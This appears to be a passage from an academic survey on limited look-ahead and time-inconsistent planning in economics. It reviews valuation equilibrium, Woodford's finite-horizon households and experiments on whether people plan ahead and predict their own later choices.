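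The agent could notice either by keeping a separate record of what the opening itself yields, which would show 2 for Up against 3 for stopping, or by forecasting its own next move. A self-forecaster with w = 2 knows that it will go Down at the second choice, so it correctly values opening with Up at 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. It opens with Up when stopping yields 1 and stops when stopping yields 3. The forecast helps because it identifies which pooled position the recorded payoffs came from.

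#### Valuation equilibrium

*Valuation equilibrium* (Jehiel and Samet, 2007) bases a solution concept on pooled values. Each player sorts its moves into similarity classes and has one valuation for each class. At every turn, it chooses a move from the available class with the highest valuation. In equilibrium, the valuation of a class equals the player's average payoff when it chooses a move from that class.

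Jehiel gives an example with two players, A and B, who take turns to take or pass. Taking ends the game:

| How the game ends | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A takes in period 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B takes in period 2 | 8/3 | 2 |
| A takes in period 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A passes in period 3 | 0 | 4 |

By backward induction, A takes in period 3, so B takes in period 2 and A passes in period 1. But suppose A assigns the same value to passing in period 1 and in period 3. If A always took in period 3, B would take in period 2, and passing would always earn A 8/3. That is more than the 2 A gets for taking in period 3, so A would start passing in period 3 too. If A always passed in period 3, B would pass in period 2 to get 4, and passing would earn A nothing, so A would go back to taking.

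In the only equilibrium, A passes in period 1, B passes half the time, and A passes a third of the time if the game reaches period 3. Passing earns A an average of ½ × 8/3 + ⅓ × 2 + ⅙ × 0 = 2, the same as taking in period 3. Passing in period 3 always earns A 0, but A still sometimes does it because its valuation of passing includes what it earned by passing in period 1.

The shared value w in the invented example meets the same consistency condition, since it equals what the agent gets whenever it reaches a position in the class. But a player in a valuation equilibrium chooses by valuations alone and has no plan to break, whereas the look-ahead planner adds w to the payoffs it can see and bases its plan on the total.

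*Coarse Q-learning* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2024) suggests that pooled values can mislead an agent that never stops exploring. It studies someone who repeatedly chooses from a changing menu, such as a diner who knows wines only by region and price range. The person keeps one valuation for each category and, after each choice, moves the chosen category's valuation towards the payoff received. If the person instead valued each wine separately and strongly tended to choose the one valued highest, they would almost always end up choosing the best wine on offer.

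With categories, the final ranking may instead depend on the valuations the person started with, several categories may end up with equal valuations, or the ranking may keep changing in a cycle. Jehiel and Satpathy trace this to how a category's average payoff depends on the menus from which the person chooses it, which in turn depend on the ranking. Their diner doesn't form plans, so the result concerns the values rather than the broken plans. Still, it gives little reason to expect more experience to correct a pooled value.

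### Woodford's households

Some economists accept that people will re-plan and build this into their models. Woodford does so in his model of monetary policy, and he thinks the reason to look ahead is that learned values are coarse. An agent with an exact value for every position could compare the positions one move away. Looking further ahead helps because it uses details of the present situation that the learned values leave out, but leaving out those details also allows plans to fail.

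A household in the model plans its spending for the current period and the next k, for every state of the economy that might arise. It maximises the expected value of

u(C_t) + βu(C_(t+1)) + … + β^k u(C_(t+k)) + β^(k+1) v(B),

where C is spending, β is a discount factor and B is the wealth that remains at the horizon. It carries out only the first step, C_t. In the next period it can see one period further, and in general it chooses a different plan.

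Woodford states that when the household plans in period t, it ignores the fact that it will look k periods ahead again in the next period. To predict its next plan correctly, it would have to work out what happens in period t + k + 1, which is beyond its planning horizon. Instead, it assumes that it will look k − 1 periods ahead next time, k − 2 the time after, and so on, as though it had a fixed end date. It assumes the same about everyone else. Rubinstein's complaint about players who understand others better than themselves therefore doesn't apply, because the household makes the same error about itself and others.

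The value v depends only on real wealth, and Woodford at first assumes that households have learned it during a long period of stable inflation. As long as that stability lasts, v is correct and households spend as they would with unlimited foresight, in line with the proof for finite trees. If the central bank then promises to hold interest rates low for some time, the household accounts for the promise only within its horizon, because v does not reflect it. Once the promise covers the whole horizon, extending it has no further effect on spending today.

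If the bank kept rates low forever, households with a fixed v would misjudge the value of their wealth forever. Woodford finds this implausible, so he lets v change with experience:

new v(B) = γ × estimate(B) + (1 − γ) × old v(B).

In this formula, γ is the speed of learning, between 0 and 1. The estimate is the value of the household's best current plan, which the household calculates for every level of wealth it might have had. Woodford uses this value instead of a record of the satisfaction the household has received because a household never experiences most levels of wealth and can never observe its satisfaction over an unlimited future.

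An agent that learns from its plans, rather than from what it receives, can learn the value of positions it never reaches. In Jehiel's tree, it would find the −1/2 after Up, Up without ever going there. But any errors in the plan also carry over into the values. In the illustration with the shared value, the agent would record 4 for the opening position, which actually brings 2. If that position lay at the frontier of a longer problem, the agent would overvalue every course that led to it.

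In a stable economy, Woodford's rule leaves correct values unchanged. He also shows that, for small departures from stability, one feature of v always converges to its correct level: how quickly extra wealth loses value as wealth grows. This learning doesn't change the household's belief about how it will plan later, the kind of belief Jehiel expects people to revise.

### Forecasts that stop after N periods

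In the N-Bounded Foresight Equilibrium, from *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, agents plan their own saving or investment over an unlimited future, but they can foresee how the economy around them will develop, including variables such as the interest rate, for only N periods. After that, they assume that these variables stay constant, for example at the last level they forecast. They use this assumption to value the distant future, rather than learning its value from past outcomes.

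Each agent carries out the current step of its plan. In the next period, it forecasts one period further, recalculates the value of everything beyond that, and chooses again. The paper attributes the resulting time inconsistency to the agents' inability to anticipate future conditions, and distinguishes it from present bias.

In equilibrium, the forecasts for the next N periods must match what would happen if everyone followed the policies they chose today. But everyone will choose again tomorrow, looking further into the future, so even forecasts within the horizon can turn out wrong. Like Woodford's households, the agents overlook both their own re-planning and everyone else's.

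In the paper's simulations of an economy that moves between good and bad times, the standard deviation of average capital was 0.265 with N = 0, 0.324 with N = 1, 0.377 with N = 2, and 0.483 in a standard approximation to full foresight. When agents expect interest rates to settle down soon, they adjust their saving less as conditions change, so capital fluctuates less.

Forecast errors in the simulations also grew as N increased, although they must eventually shrink as N approaches full foresight. Agents that foresee more changes react to more of them, which makes the economy harder to predict. The agents keep assuming that interest rates will stay constant after N periods, however often rates move.

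## Experiments on planning and on predicting one's own choices

Jehiel's argument assumes that people who have often seen themselves make the same later choice will use that knowledge when they make the earlier one. Economists have tested this with small decision trees in which the later choice is easy and the right first choice depends on it.

### Allowing for one's own next choice

Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *Do People Plan?*, gave subjects trees with two choices. The subject chose Up or Down, a random draw followed, the subject chose again, and a second draw settled the payoff. The screen showed all sixteen payoffs from the start. In one of the trees they were, in pounds:

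| First choice | First draw | Second choice Up | Second choice Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 8 or 13 | 16 or 8 |
| Up | Down | 6 or 20 | 6 or 18 |
| Down | Up | 15 or 17 | 2 or 4 |
| Down | Down | 20 or 8 | 8 or 0 |

Each draw has two equally likely outcomes, and one option is clearly better at every second choice. A subject who takes the better option ends with £20, £16, £8 or £6 after opening with Up, and with £20, £17, £15 or £8 after opening with Down. Compared in order, each payoff for Down is at least as high as the one for Up, so anyone who prefers more money should open with Down, whatever their attitude to risk. But a subject who ignores the second choice and averages all eight payoffs in each half would calculate £11.88 for Up and £9.25 for Down, and so would wrongly choose Up. Jehiel's equal-weight rule would lead an agent that can't predict its next choice to make the same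 mistake.

Every subject played four decision trees with different payoffs. Some made each choice when they reached it. Others had to commit to their second choice when they made the first. Others played in pairs, where one person made the first choice, a stranger made the second, and both received the same payoff.

| | Right first choice | Right second choice | Right first choice, by attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
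| Alone (55 people) | 34% | 97% | 35%, 38%, 35%, 27% |
| Alone, second choice fixed in advance (45 people) | 33% | 93% | 29%, 31%, 33%, 40% |
| Pairs (26 pairs) | 31% | 93% | 19%, 35%, 35%, 35% |

Bone and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the subjects who chose alone intended to make the wrong first move. Random choice would have been right half the time, so most of these subjects were following something that misled them.

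They added the pairs because they suspected that people might think about someone else's behaviour even if they didn't think about their own. Rubinstein objected to this asymmetry in games. The results show no sign of it, but 26 pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a range from first movers being right 19 percentage points less often with a partner than alone to 13 points more often.

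Fixing the second choice in advance made little difference, although performance rose slightly over the four attempts. It should have helped anyone who understood the tree but doubted that they would choose well later. Bone and colleagues suggest that it did not help more because subjects had to fix their second choices only in the half of the tree they had picked, so they did not have to work out what the other half would have brought.

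A look-ahead planner and a self-forecaster would both pass this test if they could see the whole tree. The planner would intend to take the better option at the second choice, the self-forecaster would expect to take it, and both would therefore start with Down. If neither could see as far as the second choice, they would have no later move to plan or predict, and would again make the same first move. Both models assume that a player who can see the second choice will plan or predict it correctly, and most of the subjects therefore failed to do something the models assume.

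### Planning one choice ahead or two

Hey and Knoll (2006), in *How Far Ahead Do People Plan?*, used decision trees with three choices and 64 payoffs. Their 92 subjects had to click on a payoff to see it, could leave notes on the screen, and had four attempts at the same tree. With these payoffs, people would take a different route depending on whether they looked only at the present choice, one choice further, or two choices further.

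Hey and Knoll fitted a model that allowed for mistakes at each choice. It classified 41.7 percent of subjects as not planning ahead and 58.2 percent as planning to the end, with almost nobody in between. Subjects also did better in this experiment than in the two-choice trees. In the treatment with only one correct first choice, they found it in 103 of 184 attempts, or 56 percent. Repeating the same tree may have helped them, whereas Bone and colleagues changed the payoffs every time.

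Only the missing middle group could have shown time inconsistency. Suppose a subject looks one choice ahead and gives equal weight to the options at the third choice. At the first choice, the payoffs make the worse of the two second moves look better, so the subject would plan to make it. At the second choice, the subject would look ahead to the third, find that the other move now looks better, and switch.

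In 26 of the 184 attempts, people took the route expected of those who looked one choice ahead. But in 27 attempts they took a route that suited none of the three groups. Under the model, nearly all of both resulted from slips, with an estimated slip rate of 29 percent at the second choice. Hey and Knoll recorded moves and not intentions, so a broken plan and a slip would look the same in their data.

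### Distrusting a choice one always gets right

People who neglect a later choice can also become too cautious. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) recruited 249 Americans online and gave each a dollar to invest in each of twenty problems. In one version, subjects could withdraw money at once for 1.5 times its value. Any money they left in would return, with equal chance, either 2.2 times its value or a low multiple, which was 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 depending on the problem. If the low multiple came up, subjects could take back the original amount instead. The low multiple shouldn't affect the investment, because nobody has to accept it.

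About 60 percent of subjects nevertheless invested less when the low number was lower, and they seldom accepted that number when it came up. Chakraborty and Kendall had excluded the roughly 15 percent of subjects who chose a smaller amount over a larger one more than twice. The share who invested less was close to 90 percent among subjects who had passed a separate check on whether they understood a simple lottery.

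If an investor who doesn't mind risk always takes the 1, each dollar left in is worth ½ × 2.2 + ½ × 1 = 1.6 on average, which is more than the 1.5 from withdrawing. If the low number is 0 and the investor expects to accept it by mistake with probability q, the average falls to 1.6 − q/2. This caution is therefore justified only if q is above 1/5, and these subjects made such mistakes far less often than that.

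Subjects didn't improve with practice, as the pattern was much the same in the second half of the problems and investment showed no upward trend over the twenty problems. Another 251 subjects, who faced a version with a third period, also responded to an irrelevant return and failed to learn. In the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), Kendall says that subjects saw themselves make the right second choice "over and over again" without learning from it.

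This is evidence against the third or fourth premise of Jehiel's argument, that people revise their beliefs about themselves to fit what they observe and that they act on those beliefs. The experiment measured only investments, so it doesn't show which premise failed. Subjects may have expected to make mistakes, or they may have had no belief about the later choice. Chakraborty and Kendall get the best fit from a model in which people expect to make mistakes later, especially when the options are close in value.

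Their subjects trusted their plans too little, which is the opposite of a look-ahead planner's error. Ali's explanation for lasting distrust is that people avoid the situations that would correct it, but these subjects kept reaching the second choice. Still, what happened there would not have surprised them. A cautious investor takes the 1, as planned, and never sees how much a larger investment would have earned on average, whereas the planner in Lilico's tree intends to go Up and then goes Down.

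Chakraborty and Kendall also tested rules for how people treat payoffs beyond their planning horizon. Subjects clearly didn't ignore later payoffs, because even the irrelevant low number affected their investments. Chakraborty and Kendall also reject rules that give later payoffs fixed weights regardless of probability, because subjects tended to invest more when the high return was more likely, although that difference wasn't statistically significant in the two-period problems. These results count against using Jehiel's rules for this task. They provide little evidence about longer problems because, as Chakraborty and Kendall note, people may be able to look ahead over all three periods.

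A still simpler task produced far fewer mistakes. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, asked people to choose one of two boxes and then one of the two amounts of money in it. Subjects chose the box with the smaller top prize only 5.73 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears, because someone who ignored the second choice and compared the average amounts would also usually have picked the right box. The design has nine boxes, which make 35 pairs with different top prizes, and the box with the higher average has the smaller top prize in only four of them. If all pairs came up equally often, a subject who relied on averages would choose wrongly about 11 percent of the time.

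Gonçalves and colleagues also paid a separate group to predict what the first group had done. The predictors overestimated how often others made mistakes, much as Chakraborty and Kendall's investors seemed to overestimate their own. They also inferred too little from others' mistakes. People who chose the wrong box were over 10 percentage points more likely to take the smaller amount from it, but the predictors' beliefs reflected only about a ninth of what the first mistake revealed. These results don't support the naive equilibrium's assumption that people predict others correctly.

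### How far players look in games

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) measured look-ahead more directly in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, by recording which payoffs bargainers looked at. Two players had three rounds to agree on how to divide a sum that shrank after each refusal. If the sums were $5, $2.50 and $1.25, for instance, the player who proposes in the last round could keep almost all of the $1.25. The other player would therefore have to offer about $1.25 in the second round and would keep the remaining $1.25. That player should then accept about $1.25 in the first round, whereas an even split of the $5 would give each player $2.50.

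Subjects offered $2.11 on average, well above the $1.25 that backward induction gives. They might have been generous, or afraid that the other player would reject a low offer as unfair. Johnson and colleagues therefore had some subjects bargain with computer players, which the subjects knew would play by backward induction. Offers fell by only 27 cents, to $1.84. After instruction in backward induction, they fell by another 62 cents, to $1.22.

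The records of what subjects looked at fit this reading. Uninstructed subjects didn't look at the later sums in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers settled around $1.68, about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied a game in which it is easy to count how many moves ahead a player must look. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by leaving five items and then one. With two to four items left, a player needs to see only that the opponent will have to take the last one, so k = 1 is enough. With six to eight left, a player needs k = 3 to see the win: the opponent's reply, the player's own next move, and the opponent's last move.

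| Items left | k needed to see the win | Wrong moves in the first four training rounds | Wrong moves in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 35.1% | 10.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 35.4% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 3 | 20.8% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.4% |

The sharp drop between six items and four suggests that many beginners could see one move ahead but not three. Their play improved quickly with experience. Of Rampal's 154 subjects, 74 first trained for twelve rounds, and the share of their pairs in which someone made a wrong move fell from 36.5 percent in the first two rounds to 5.4 percent in the last two.

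This doesn't show that their look-ahead grew longer. A player who has learned that leaving five items is good can win with a short look-ahead, because the lesson works as a correct frontier value. Players in this game also couldn't show the inconsistency Jehiel described, because the only payoffs come at the end.

Feedback may explain the contrast with the investment task. A player who gives up a winning position loses the game a few moves later, while a subject who invests too little earns somewhat less on average, which is hard to notice when earnings also vary by chance.

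Rampal also tested what players believe about each other. Before each game, both players said whether they wanted to move first. The first mover earned 500 points for winning and the second mover earned 200, while losing earned either player 50. Moving first therefore earns more on average only if the opponent makes a mistake more than a third of the time. Almost four-fifths of the trainees asked to move first in round 1, but only 2.7 percent did in round 12. When they later played both beginners and trained players, they asked to move first significantly more often against beginners.

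That was a reasonable gamble for about two rounds. During those rounds, trained players who moved first against beginners averaged 216 points and those who moved second averaged 194, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the last two rounds the beginners had learned, and first movers averaged 64 points while second movers averaged 200. In a second experiment, trained players had to judge opponents by watching them play a computer, and they took the gamble more often against those who had lost. People can evidently form useful beliefs about another player's limited foresight, even though Bone and colleagues' first movers failed to allow for a partner's obvious next choice.

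Other evidence is also consistent with limited foresight but can't isolate it as the cause. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) analyses more than 40 years of a sequential game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants' departures from the best strategy fit a model with limited foresight. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) cites a 1986 experiment on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Pairs usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four. Limited foresight would explain this, but so would a belief that the other player might be committed to reciprocating cooperation.

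### Whether people learn to predict themselves

Most research on self-prediction concerns present bias. In *Learning about one's self*, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) had participants decide how much of a tedious task to do on each of two dates. In the week before each date, they predicted how much they would do and said whether they wanted to commit themselves.

At first, participants did less than they had predicted, as naive people with present bias would. After the first date, they revised their predictions by about as much as Bayes' rule implies. Participants who had a different task on the second date learned just as well. This result is relevant to Ali's worry that self-knowledge in one area may not help in another, although two laboratory chores are more alike than procrastination and addiction.

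Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that an inability to learn from one's own behaviour doesn't explain why people stay naive. But the participants underestimated how much their first experience would teach them. This error could slow learning, because people who make it might see too little reason to experiment.

These results support Jehiel's third premise for people whose weights change. People with a short view should also be able to compare a prediction with what they later did, since this ability doesn't depend on why the two differ. The appropriate response may differ, however. Committing may help a participant who works less than planned, but a commitment to go on would harm the agent in Lilico's tree.

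The procedure may also have encouraged learning. Participants had to state a prediction, act, and then predict again, whereas Chakraborty and Kendall never asked their investors what they expected to do. Bone and colleagues similarly point out that asking people for a plan may give them the idea of making one. People may learn about themselves only when something prompts them to compare their predictions with their actions, but this experiment and Chakraborty and Kendall's differ in too many other ways to establish this.

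People can also understand their future choices better than their predictions suggest. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, observe that studies of naivety typically make people name a single future choice, which hides any uncertainty they have. For example, the agent described earlier that can't tell two versions of Lilico's tree apart goes Up again 60 percent of the time. If asked for one answer, it would say Up and be wrong 40 percent of the time, even though it knows exactly how often it turns back.

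People might also predict their behaviour correctly but misunderstand why they behave that way. The registered experiment *Misinterpreting yourself or rational updating about own self-control problems* tests a theory by Heidhues and colleagues about people who put too little effort into a task and forget what they had learned about its benefits. On this theory, they conclude from their low effort that the task isn't worth much, and so come to predict their effort accurately but for the wrong reason. An agent in Lilico's tree could similarly conclude that it doesn't really want the 2. It would then correctly forecast Down and behave like a self-forecaster, until it met a tree where no loss followed.

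Jehiel's second premise, that people observe what they do, has had less attention. *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, a project registered at Caltech to run from March 2026 to June 2027, will test whether people understand how present bias affected their past behaviour as well as how it will affect their future behaviour.

### Separating the planner from the self-forecaster

None of these experiments separates a look-ahead planner from a self-forecaster. To do that, an experimenter would need a payoff that comes into view only after the first move and reverses the subject's ranking of the second moves. Lilico's and Jehiel's problems both have this feature. If subjects saw payoffs only one period ahead and played each problem many times, their first moves would eventually differ:

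| First move after practice | Lilico's problem | Jehiel's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead planner | Up | Up |
| Self-forecaster | Down | Down |
| Someone who remembers what each opening earned | Down | Up |

The experimenter needs both problems. Lilico's alone wouldn't show whether a subject is forecasting their own choices or remembering which opening paid more, and a subject who relies on memory in this way could not be told apart from a planner using only Jehiel's. A subject who remembers the hidden payoffs would also choose as in the last row. The experimenter would also need to compare early and late rounds, because a cautious subject who knows something is hidden might take the certain 1 from the start.

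Bone and colleagues also point out that subjects asked what they intend to do next have no incentive to answer honestly if they needn't follow their stated plan, and that forcing them to follow it turns the report into a commitment. If subjects are paid for accurate predictions, they can win by doing whatever they predicted, which is the problem Levi found in bets on one's own choices. Gonçalves and colleagues avoided this by paying other people to make the predictions, but those predictions can't show what the person choosing believed. An experimenter could keep the reward for accuracy small compared with the payoffs in the tree, so that subjects would rarely gain by making a worse move to fulfil a prediction.
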